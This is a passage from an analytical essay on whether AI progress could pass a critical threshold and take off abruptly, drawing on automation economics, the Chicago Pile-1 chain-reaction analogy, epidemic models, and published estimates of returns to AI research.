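The dates support Christiano in this case. Karl Benz patented his car in 1886, and Ford did not begin selling the Model T until 1908, which gave observers more than twenty years to watch cars improve. Cars also had no single minimum requirement comparable to the width of an ocean. A car that was unreliable on long journeys could still be useful in town, so cars could replace horses one kind of trip at a time. But his critics are right that plotting both curves helps only after the second technology exists, so a forecaster in 1880 could not have used this method to predict cars.

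AI is more like the car when customers can give it one task at a time, and more like the transatlantic aeroplane when only a complete job has value. Economists have recently studied which case is more common.

### Bottleneck tasks

The blog Cold Takes warns that automating "almost everything" could be very different from automating everything, because the few remaining human tasks could slow the rest down. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula for this effect in AI research. Output depends on the number of human researchers, the amount of AI labour, the share of tasks that AI can do, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. At an elasticity of zero, extra work on one task cannot make up for any shortfall in another. Tadepalli uses 0.61.

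The table applies the formula to a laboratory with AI labour equal to 99 times its human staff. Output is 1 when people do all the work.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Output at elasticity 0 | Output at elasticity 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 68 |
| 99% | 100 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

Output rises tenfold between 90% and 99% if the elasticity is zero, but only by about half if it is 0.61. The last 1% adds nothing in either case, because the laboratory already makes full use of its people and AI labour. This agrees with Christiano's view that people will be contributing only modestly by the time they leave a process entirely.

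The result changes if AI labour is unlimited. At an elasticity of zero, human tasks still hold output to 100 when AI can do 99% of the work, but nothing limits output once AI can do all of it. The argument from full replacement therefore requires both a missing final skill and a large surplus of AI labour already available when AI gains it.

Output growth also depends on how quickly the human share of tasks shrinks. With unlimited AI labour and an elasticity of zero, output is one divided by that share. If the share halves every year, output doubles every year. If it falls by ten percentage points a year, output follows a hyperbola, reaching 2 after five years, 10 after nine and infinity after ten. But if the share is 1/(1 + *t*) after *t* years, output grows only linearly.

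In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), Farboodi, Koh and Xia find that the share of tasks done by people eventually declines as a power law in time, a family of curves that includes this last example. That makes a sudden end to human work unlikely in their model, although economic growth can still become explosive once capital accumulates. Jones and Tonetti also expect slow acceleration. In their model, calibrated to economic history, human tasks hold back output even after rapidly improving machines have taken over most other tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts their model with one by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can become unlimited despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. So these economists disagree more about how quickly AI will remove bottlenecks than about whether they exist.

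Checking AI's work may be one of the last bottlenecks. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), even if AI does 99% of the work, the essential human oversight that makes up the other 1% will limit growth. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), Demirer, Horton and colleagues show how the need for checking can create a threshold inside a single firm. In their model, AI can carry out several consecutive steps as a chain, and a person checks only the final output. A longer chain saves checking time but is more likely to contain a mistake.

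Suppose a job has four steps, each of which takes a person an hour. AI can instead do all four almost instantly, but a person then spends an hour checking the result and restarts the chain if it is wrong. If each step succeeds with probability *q*, the AI route takes 1/*q*⁴ hours on average. That is 7.7 hours when *q* is 60%, 4 hours at about 71% and 1.5 hours at 90%. A firm that picks the faster route gains nothing as *q* rises from 60% to 70%, then moves all four steps to AI together once *q* passes about 71%.

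The time the job takes does not jump, however, because the firm switches when both routes take four hours, and the time falls smoothly from there. As with the guns, one measure jumps (the number of steps AI performs) while another changes only its rate (the time the job takes). *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) also finds that firms may have to automate several tasks together even when AI improves smoothly, because automating one task lets workers concentrate on the others, which changes the value of automating those.

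Demirer and colleagues tested their model with data on which work tasks AI can do and which it already does. They took the order of the tasks partly from practitioners' descriptions of business processes and partly from a language model. The tasks that AI does occur in consecutive blocks far more often than they would by chance. AI is also more likely to do a given kind of task in workflows where it does the neighbouring tasks. This is good evidence that neighbouring tasks affect each other's automation, but it describes how firms divide work between people and AI, not how suddenly they changed that division.

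Even if each firm switches abruptly, the economy as a whole may change gradually. Firms will switch at different levels of AI reliability, depending on how hard their steps are and how much checking costs. If their thresholds are spread evenly between 60% and 90%, and reliability rises by ten percentage points a year, a third of them will switch each year. A sudden change across the economy would require many firms to have nearly the same threshold, or one improvement in AI large enough to pass most firms' thresholds at once.

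## Critical thresholds and the nuclear chain reaction

When a technology passes a payoff threshold, people suddenly benefit from earlier improvements, such as increases in the speed of aeroplanes before they could cross an ocean. A critical threshold, by contrast, occurs in a process where units produce more units, at the point where each begins to produce more than one successor on average. Below that point (in the subcritical range) every disturbance dies away, while above it (in the supercritical range) a disturbance can grow until something stops it. Yudkowsky and Soares have this kind of threshold in mind when they compare AI to nuclear fission.

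### The multiplication factor

When a neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus may split, releasing energy and usually two or three new neutrons. Some of these escape or are absorbed by nuclei that don't split, while others split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. Nave's *Control Rods for Fission Reactors* gives the average number released as 2.4, so *k* cannot exceed that. In a power reactor, operators keep *k* only just above 1. The generation time is the average time between a fission and those it causes.

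If *k* is below one, a single added neutron leads on average to *k* neutrons in the next generation, *k*² in the one after, and so on, so the whole chain contains an average of *S* = 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … neutrons. Multiplying this sum by *k* gives the same sum without its first term, so *kS* = *S* − 1 and *S* = 1/(1 − *k*). The average chain has two neutrons if *k* is 0.5, 100 if it is 0.99 and 1,000 if it is 0.999.

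The formula stops applying when *k* reaches one, because the sum no longer has a limit. The table below starts with a million neutrons and adds no more from outside.

| Generations | *k* = 0.999 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 905,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,105,000 |
| 1,000 | 368,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,717,000 |
| 10,000 | 45 | 1,000,000 | 21.9 billion |

After 100 generations, the populations in the first and last columns differ by only about a fifth. After 10,000, one has nearly died out and the other has grown about 22,000-fold, although their values of *k* differ by 0.2%. *k* rises smoothly as someone adds uranium, and, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, the neutrons do not start hitting the uranium any harder at the threshold.

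Outcomes on either side of the threshold diverge only after many generations, so the length of a generation determines how abrupt the divergence looks. Ten thousand generations take ten seconds if each lasts a thousandth of a second, and ten thousand years if each lasts a year.

### Advance notice below the threshold

The formula 1/(1 − *k*) also means that a subcritical pile of uranium responds more and more strongly as it nears the threshold, with the neutron count doubling each time the gap between *k* and one halves. The U.S. Department of Energy's training handbook *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993) gives the example of a reactor with a *k* of 0.6 and a source that supplies 100 neutrons per generation, where the total settles at 250 per generation. Raising *k* to 0.8 would double that to 500, and raising it to 0.9 would double it again.

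Reactor operators use this to find the threshold before they reach it. In another of the handbook's examples, they withdraw a control rod, which absorbs neutrons, a little at a time. The detector shows 50 counts per second at the start, 67 after four inches, 120 after eight and 500 after twelve. Dividing the starting count by each later count gives 0.75, 0.42 and 0.10. On this trend, the ratio would reach zero at about 13 inches, where the reactor will become critical.

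The forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. An exponential curve through the readings at zero and eight inches predicts 186 counts at twelve inches, far below 500, and has no threshold at any distance. A straight line through the reciprocals of the same two readings puts the threshold at 13.7 inches. Both forecasters have the same smooth data, but only the one who knows what kind of process produced it has a reason to use the reciprocals.

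Another sign, according to the handbook, is how long the neutron count takes to settle at its new level after each step. This takes a minute or two, and it takes longer the closer the reactor is to the threshold.

### Chicago Pile-1

In late 1942, a team led by the physicist Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, under the stands of a sports field at the University of Chicago. It was a stack of graphite blocks with lumps of uranium and uranium oxide inside. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium-235. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) records that the scientists had already built thirty smaller experimental piles, all subcritical.

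In *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, Fermi (1952) reports how the team tracked the pile's approach to the threshold. Every night they left indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. The reading was 42 counts per minute at the 15th layer, 221 at the 29th, 1,360 at the 45th and 12,400 at the 54th. A larger pile would give a higher reading even without getting closer to the threshold, so Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the reading. The result fell steadily and reached zero at about the 56th layer.

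Early estimates from these figures would have been rough. A straight line through Fermi's values for layers 15 and 29 reaches zero at layer 49. Using layers 36 and 45 gives 53, and using layers 51 and 54 gives 56. The forecast improved as the pile grew, and the early errors were on the safe side because they put criticality too early. The team stopped at the 57th layer, with cadmium strips in place to absorb neutrons and hold *k* below one.

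On 2 December Fermi's team withdrew the last control rod in stages. After each stage the neutron count rose and then levelled off, as Fermi had predicted. Before the final stage, he told a colleague that the count would now "climb and continue to climb". With all the cadmium out, *k* was about 1.0006.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of their book's online supplement, that the radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, which makes 14 doublings, or about a 16,000-fold increase. Fermi, however, gives a doubling time of about a minute with all the cadmium out. The Department of Energy history also describes 28 minutes of operation, but a footnote gives a later start of 3:36 p.m., only 17 minutes before the shutdown. In 17 minutes, the radioactivity would have increased 360-fold if it doubled every two minutes and 131,000-fold if it doubled every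 minute. The exponential growth is well established, but the total increase is very uncertain.

The crossing was also hard to notice without a neutron detector, because the first run ended at about half a watt and gave off very little heat. Growth was extremely slow close to the threshold. Fermi found that when one of the control strips was a centimetre from its critical position, the neutron count took about four hours to change by a factor of 2.7.

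Growth past a critical threshold can still be slow. If each round of AI improving AI took six months and had a multiplication factor of 1.1, the pace of improvement would take more than three and a half years to double. A fast takeoff would require a factor well above one, short rounds, or both.

### Delayed neutrons

Fission releases most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, almost instantly. About 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 come from fragments of the split nuclei, which release them seconds later on average. These delayed neutrons greatly lengthen the average generation time. Nave gives the example of a reactor with a *k* of 1.001, where the reaction rate doubles every 693 generations. Doubling would take 0.7 seconds if every neutron took a thousandth of a second, but it takes 64 seconds if 0.65% of them take 14 seconds, which is long enough for mechanical controls to respond.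 *Generation Time* gives another example, in which prompt neutrons take 0.00005 seconds and delayed neutrons raise the average to 0.08 seconds, about 1,600 times as long.

In Fermi's pile, prompt neutrons alone had a multiplication factor of about 0.9935 × 1.0006, or 0.994. This was subcritical, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrived. That limit disappears when *k* reaches 1/0.9935, or about 1.0065. Above this second threshold, called prompt criticality, prompt neutrons alone can make the reaction grow. At a *k* of 1.01, a reactor with Nave's prompt generation time would double its power about five times a second.

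Yudkowsky and Soares describe a margin of little more than half a percent in the neutron multiplication factor as the difference between a working reactor and an explosion. A reactor that crosses this margin can destroy itself through heat and steam, but its fuel is too dilute to explode like an atomic bomb. The comparison is still useful for AI because it shows that a feedback loop's speed can depend on its slowest necessary part. An AI research loop might at first grow only with help from human work or lengthy experiments. If it could later grow without them, it could speed up sharply even though its own multiplication factor had risen only slightly.

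Fermi knew about delayed neutrons and stopped well short of prompt criticality. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the safe outcome to this understanding, since the pile had few of the precautions a modern reactor would need. They also note gaps in physicists' understanding. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the expected force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not react. An unknown effect in Fermi's pile might similarly have raised *k* as the neutron count grew, perhaps faster than anyone could respond.

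### Epidemics

An infectious disease has a similar factor, the reproduction number *R*, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. The same formula applies when *R* is below one. If *R* is 0.9, each case from abroad leads to ten cases on average, including itself, but if *R* is 1.1, cases can multiply.

However, an epidemic runs out of people to infect as they become immune. In the simplest model, which assumes that everyone starts out susceptible and that people mix at random, the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, *z*, satisfies *z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*). About 2% of people catch it if *R* is 1.01, 18% if it is 1.1 and 80% if it is 2. The curve has a corner at the threshold but no jump, like the magnetisation of iron. A process that has only just passed a critical threshold may therefore stop before it has had much effect.

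Chance matters too, because *R* and *k* are averages. In the same model, a single case of a disease with an *R* of 1.1 has about an 82% chance of starting a chain that dies out by itself. A supercritical process that starts small may have to start several times before it keeps growing.

### Tipping points that do not reverse

Fermi's team could stop their reaction by putting a control rod back, and health authorities can shrink an epidemic by bringing *R* below one. But some systems do not return to their earlier state when what changed them is removed. In a shallow lake, plants on the bottom help keep the water clear. If too much fertiliser washes in, algae can cloud the water and kill the plants. Cutting the fertiliser back to its level just before the collapse does not clear the lake, because the plants are gone.

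A short equation reproduces this behaviour. Let *x* be the state of a system and *c* the strength of an outside cause, with d*x*/d*t* = *c* + *x* − *x*³. When *c* is zero, the system can rest at either −1 or 1. If it starts at −1 and *c* rises slowly, *x* rises gradually to about −0.58. When *c* passes 0.385, the lower resting point disappears, and *x* climbs to about 1.15. The system then returns to the lower state only when *c* falls below −0.385, so reducing *c* to zero is not enough to bring it back.

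The distinction matters for responding to an AI takeoff after it begins. If takeoff resembled a nuclear pile, removing computing power might stop it. But if companies had already dismantled the human organisations that AI replaced, removing the AI would not restore those organisations.

### From Turing's minds to Yudkowsky's

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, compared minds to atomic piles in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He was answering the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to. Turing granted that someone might put an idea into a machine and get only a brief response, as when a hammer strikes a piano string or a neutron enters a pile below critical size. But a pile above critical size would respond quite differently.

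Turing thought that most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to one produces less than one idea in reply on average. He suggested that in a small proportion of minds, one idea may lead to a whole theory made of further ideas. Animals' minds seemed to him very definitely subcritical. He then asked whether a machine could be made supercritical. He did not claim this argument was convincing, and described the passage as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

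In Turing's comparison, ideas multiply, and a mind could develop one theory after another without becoming more intelligent. In 1965, Good described a different loop, in which machines design better machines. In the mid-2000s, Yudkowsky combined the two, arguing that an AI could suddenly become far more intelligent once it passed a critical point. He recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Physicists then needed hours or weeks to split a handful of nuclei, but nine years later Fermi's pile sustained a chain reaction.

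In *Cascades Cycles Insight*, from his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky used the pile to show that a cycle can keep repeating the same step and still behave very differently once its multiplication factor passes one. He and Soares used it again in 2025 in response to the smoothness of METR's curve.

The pile is a counterexample to the claim that a gradual change in a cause must have a gradual effect, but it is not evidence that AI research has a multiplication factor close to one. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody understands AI nearly as well as Fermi understood chain reactions. They argue that when experts warn of a possible explosion but cannot calculate where the threshold lies, people should worry more, not less. That is reasonable if there are good independent grounds for expecting a threshold, because not knowing where a threshold lies makes it more dangerous but no more likely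 to exist.

### Objections to the analogy

People often confuse two kinds of abrupt change in the history of the atomic bomb. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, distinguishes between a nuclear pile's shift from almost inert to highly reactive and the jump in explosive power that nuclear weapons brought. Chemical explosives also rely on chain reactions, so the jump came from the new source of energy. Grace sees no obvious equivalent of that in AI.

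Grace also considers whether the need for a critical mass might have caused the jump by ruling out weak nuclear weapons. But scientists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if bombs had improved gradually over that period, explosives would still have advanced as much each year as they would have in about a thousand years at the earlier rate. Someone who accepts the fission analogy for AI therefore has no extra reason to expect a leap on the scale of the first atomic bomb.

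A more technical objection is that a nuclear pile has two variables, *k* and the number of neutrons, while the simplest models of self-improving AI have one. The amount and arrangement of the uranium set *k*, the factor by which the neutrons multiply each generation. If *k* is 0.99, the reaction dies out even if it starts with a thousand times as many neutrons. In the simplest AI models, intelligence both does the improving and is the thing improved, so there is no separate factor for someone outside the loop to raise. Critics suggest fire as a closer comparison, because whether a fire keeps going depends on how much heat is already there. A match may fail to light a damp log that a blowtorch would set burning.

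This objection weakens the analogy but does not defeat it. Developers control some of the inputs to AI research from outside, including computing power, which could correspond to the uranium. The two variables are also not fully separate in a working reactor. As its power rises, the fuel and coolant heat up, which changes *k*. Designers normally ensure that heat lowers *k*, but at Chernobyl in 1986 steam raised it. Fermi's pile ran at such low power that these effects hardly mattered. In AI research, each improvement might make the next one easier or harder to find, so a factor measured today might not hold for long.

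Some people reply to the analogy that every self-reinforcing process eventually reaches a limit. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the limit need not be low, and that a bullet is dangerous even though its speed is finite. They are right that we can conclude little from the mere existence of a limit. In the epidemic model, however, a process can be supercritical and still stop early.

The objection that most feedback loops die out is harder to answer. Hanson made a version of it in 2008, when he argued that cycles of mutual improvement are common but usually run out quickly. A loop can exist and still add little to the first improvement. If each improvement to a set of tools leads to further improvements a tenth as large, the total gain is only 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.11, times the first one. Evidence that AI helps with AI research therefore shows that a loop exists, but not that it is close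 to critical.

Fission chain reactions also usually die out. Uranium ore almost never sustains one in the ground, although deposits at Oklo in Gabon did so about two billion years ago. To get *k* above one, Fermi's team needed large quantities of exceptionally pure graphite and uranium, and Fermi thought that obtaining them was probably the greatest difficulty of the project. The thirty earlier piles had failed to sustain a reaction, but they were a poor base rate for the next one because its builders were deliberately raising *k*. AI companies are also trying to strengthen their feedback loop, so the many loops that died out without such efforts are weak evidence about this one.

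But effort alone could not have been enough, because no quantity or purity of uranium would have brought *k* to one if each fission had released fewer than one neutron on average. In 1939, physicists measured the neutrons from fission and learned that a chain reaction might be possible. Three years later, they built a pile that could sustain one.

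## Whether AI that improves AI has a critical threshold

In AI research, the rough counterpart to the neutron count that physicists measured in 1939 is how much further improvement each improvement in AI makes possible. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called this the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Good had thought that an explosion would unquestionably follow once machines could design better machines, but Yudkowsky thought that whether one followed depended on the size of the returns, and he described three possibilities.

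The first is an "intelligence fizzle". In many computer science problems, each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computation. Suppose *w* units of work improve an AI system by ln(*w*) units, and the system then adds this improvement to the work. If *w* is 1,000, the improvement is 6.908 units at first and 6.915 after reinvestment, and further rounds add almost nothing.

The second, "intelligence combustion", resembles the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades as people reinvested their discoveries. AI would gradually take over intellectual work, and growth would speed up just as gradually. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson. In the third, an "intelligence explosion", AI might improve far faster than any economy has grown, because it could redesign itself. People have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers, but they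 could never use them to make the equivalent changes to themselves, such as enlarging their brains or speeding up their neurons.

None of these arguments measures the returns to AI research. Yudkowsky wanted people to state their positions as return-on-investment curves that historical data could contradict. He expected the problem to look more like economics than physics, because an AI system or a company that runs short of one input will look for a way around the shortage, whereas uranium in a reactor does not push the control rods back out. Several researchers have since proposed such curves, mostly for improvements in software.

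### A growth model with a threshold

The usual model is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

where *A* is a measure of AI capability, *k* sets the overall speed, and *r* is how strongly the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached. A 1% rise in *A* makes *A* improve about *r*% faster. Growth is exponential if *r* is exactly 1, slower than exponential if *r* is lower, and hyperbolic if *r* is higher.

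If *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.5 a year, the solution is (1 + 0.05*t*)^10 when *r* is 0.9 and 1/(1 − 0.05*t*)^10 when *r* is 1.1.

| Years | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 1.0 | *r* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| 10 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 269 | 1,808 | about 1 million |
| 19 | 795 | 13,360 | about 10 trillion |
| 20 | 1,024 | 22,026 | no finite value |

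After one year the three columns differ by less than 3%. After five years they differ by a factor of two, well within the uncertainty of most measurements of AI capability. But only the last column reaches infinity, at year 20.

Moving *r* from just below the threshold to just above it makes little difference to early growth. After five years, *A* is 11.8 when *r* is 0.99, 12.2 when *r* is 1, and 12.6 when *r* is 1.01. A loop just above the threshold would also take a very long time to run away, because the formula reaches infinity at year 1/(*k*(*r* − 1)), which is year 200 when *r* is 1.01 and later still when *r* is closer to 1.

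Being subcritical also has a milder effect here than in a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out. When *r* is 0.9, *A* keeps growing indefinitely, although its growth rate falls from 50% a year to 40% after five years. A head start shrinks in percentage terms when *r* is below the threshold and grows only when *r* is above it. If one of two laboratories begins 1% ahead of the other, its lead after five years is 0.8% when *r* is 0.9, 1% when *r* is 1, and 1.33% when *r* is 1.1.

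### Where the exponent comes from

The exponent comes from a model of how societies produce ideas, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is the productivity of each. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, which allows for researchers duplicating work or getting in each other's way, so doubling their number multiplies their output by only 2^*λ*. The exponent *β* is above zero, which allows for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. Because *β* is above zero, the exponent on *A* is below 1, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially if the number of researchers stays fixed. In Jones's account, technology has kept growing exponentially because the number of researchers has grown exponentially too.

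AI could supply the researchers. To put this into Jones's equation, let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the number of AI researchers that one unit of computing power can run, and let *C* be the amount of computing power. If AI does all the research, the workforce *L* is *C* × *A*, and the equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

With a fixed amount of computing power, this is the growth model above with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*, so *r* is above 1 whenever *λ* is larger than *β*. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies its output by 2^*λ*, but makes the next doubling 2^*β* times as hard. That doubling therefore takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long. If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.5, *r* is 1.1 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. If *β* is 0.7, *r* is 0.9 and each doubling takes about 7% more time.

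Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this is a model of a labour explosion more than an intelligence explosion, because *A* measures how many AI researchers the hardware can run rather than how clever they are. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) also uses *r*, but for the ratio *λ*/*β*. The ratio and the exponent 1 + *λ* − *β* both cross one where *λ* equals *β*, but they generally differ elsewhere. If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.2, for example, the exponent is 1.4 and the ratio is 3. From here on, "the returns ratio" means *λ*/*β*. It is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles.

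The returns ratio, *λ*/*β*, is useful because people can estimate it from historical data. In Jones's equation, the growth rate of efficiency, *A*, is *δL*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*), where *L* is the research workforce. This rate stays constant only if *λ* times the growth rate of *L* equals *β* times the growth rate of *A*. When it is constant, dividing the growth rate of *A* by the growth rate of *L* gives *λ*/*β* without measuring the exponents separately. Applying this estimate to AI assumes that AI systems doing research will face the same returns as the human researchers in the data.

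### Estimates from past research

Eth and Davidson imagine a laboratory with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same hardware can then run two AI researchers. If the second doubling needs six papers and the third needs 18, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second needs three papers and the third 4.5, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, and the threshold between them is where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

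Eth and Davidson rely mainly on data from the research group Epoch AI. Between 2012 and 2022, the efficiency of image-recognition software doubled about every nine months. Epoch measured the workforce by counting the people who published papers on the subject, and its central estimate of the returns ratio for image recognition was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. Only the image-recognition and reinforcement-learning figures come from the kind of AI that companies now build, and the reinforcement-learning figure measures how much data a system needs, not how much computing power.

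Eth and Davidson then raise their best guess to between 1 and 4, because these figures leave out improvements made after a model's main training and improvements that let AI do new things. They reduce it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which AI does the research but the stock of hardware has stopped growing. That range includes values above and below the threshold, so the historical evidence does not settle the main question.

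A loop below the threshold can still be fast. In one of their examples, AI has just automated all AI research, and the first software doubling takes a month. With a returns ratio of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year, which they think is roughly comparable to the recent pace of AI progress from all sources. With a ratio of 3, the next three doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and the formula reaches infinity in less than three months.

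In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to narrow the estimate by making five adjustments to Epoch's figure for image recognition.

| Reason for the adjustment | Returns ratio afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting figure for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| AI improves after its main training as well | 4 |
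| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new, larger scales of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse between now and 2030 | 1.2 |

Their median estimate of the ratio is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and they give about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate once AI had automated AI research. Each of the five adjustments changes the ratio by a factor of more than 1.2, so omitting any one of them would matter more than the gap between the median and the threshold of 1. Leaving out any one of the last three would put the ratio well above the threshold, while leaving out either of the first two would put it below. The 60% is a reasonable summary of this uncertainty, but it rests on judgement at almost every step.

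Their central case is also much less explosive than "supercritical" suggests. With their typical values for the other parameters, a ratio of 1.2 makes each doubling take only about 3% less time than the one before. They assume that the ratio falls steadily to zero as software approaches the best possible performance, which they guess is between 6 and 16 factors of ten away. The ratio would drop below 1 after about a sixth of that distance, so progress would speed up slightly and then slow down.

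Much of the acceleration that Davidson and Houlden forecast comes from the initial automation of research. They imagine replacing every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and estimate that software progress would then run between 2 and 32 times as fast as before, with a median of 8. They also assume that software accounts for half of recent AI progress, so a constant eightfold speed-up would fit four years of overall AI progress into one. They think there is a 60% chance of getting at least three years of progress in one year, and a 20% chance of getting at least ten. The first of these outcomes doesn't require a critical threshold. It requires only a faster rate of progress, and that rate will rise gradually if companies automate research gradually.

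### The strength of the loop today

These estimates concern a future in which AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks whether the loop is already above the threshold while people still do much of the work. The test is whether AI progress would keep accelerating if all outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power, stopped growing.

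They multiply three numbers. The first is the return to research, which is the same returns ratio as before, except that research now includes computing power as well as people. They set it at 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the resources going into research have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable. The third is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate that the score rises by about 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7).

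The product of the three numbers is above 1 if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain by comparing two Claude models that are 16 points apart. When the first came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a more recent survey, engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the product is roughly 0.56. The gain would have had to be nearly twelvefold for the product to reach 1.

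This calculation is ingenious but uncertain. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, so the true figure for the period is probably lower than 9%. On the other hand, 9% is an average over a time when AI was becoming more useful to researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the latest points to be worth more than the early ones. The result also depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. They also list an estimate of tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would raise the first number from 1 to 2.1 and the product to about 1.2, above the threshold, if nothing else changed. Faster growth in research inputs would push the product back down, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation supports, at most, the conclusion that the loop is probably still subcritical and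 getting stronger.

A loop can also be strong for a time and then weaken. Suppose that training an AI model has two necessary parts, each using 50 units of computing power, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced that part's use to zero, the total would fall only from 100 units to 50, and progress would stall at a twofold gain until someone improved the other part. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking whether a change worked takes few resources, and this unevenness would make spurts more likely.

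For the same reason, the loop could run away only in a narrow sense. AI systems might keep getting better at making algorithms efficient, a task with a clear score, while improving much more slowly at work that nobody knows how to score. The takeoff dispute is about the broader abilities, so a threshold in algorithmic efficiency would settle it only if gains there carried over to everything else.

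### Computing power and experiments

The most common objection to a software-driven takeoff is that research needs experiments, and experiments need computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into the final training of models. The data behind the returns ratio come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to extra researchers may have come from extra hardware.

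A simple way to include this is to model research effort as *L*^*α* × *C*^(1 − *α*), where *α* is the importance of labour compared with computing power. The exponent in the growth model then falls from 1 + *λ* − *β* to 1 + *αλ* − *β*. If labour and computing power matter equally, *α* is 0.5. Doubling the AI workforce on the same hardware then adds only 41% to research effort, and the effective returns ratio halves, for example from 1.4 to 0.7. Davidson and Houlden's ratio of 1.2 already includes an allowance for this.

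In that formula, a large enough workforce can always make up for a shortage of hardware. If it cannot, the objection becomes much stronger. Suppose that research effort is 2*LC*/(*L* + *C*), which can never exceed twice the computing power however many researchers there are. When *L* and *C* are equal, a 1% increase in labour adds 0.5% to research effort. Once the AI workforce has grown ninefold on the same hardware, the same increase adds only 0.1%. A loop with a returns ratio of 3 would start above the threshold, at 1.5, and fall below it, to 0.3. Software would have improved ninefold by then.

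Nobody knows which formula is closer to the truth. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, had earlier tried to measure how far labour can replace computing power in AI research. They looked at how companies responded to changes in the relative price of the two, but the result was inconclusive. Researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* guessed that they would work 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. This implies that their output is proportional to computing power raised to an exponent of roughly 0.22, a fairly weak dependence. But they were imagining the same number of people with less hardware, not a workforce hundreds of times larger sharing the existing hardware.

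Eth and Davidson give several reasons why the limit might be loose. More efficient software lets the same hardware run more experiments each year. AI researchers could plan experiments more carefully, catch bugs before starting and stop a run as soon as its result was clear. They could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that the first reason is weaker if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best current models, because experiments would then need more computing power as the models improved, and this may cancel the gains from efficiency.

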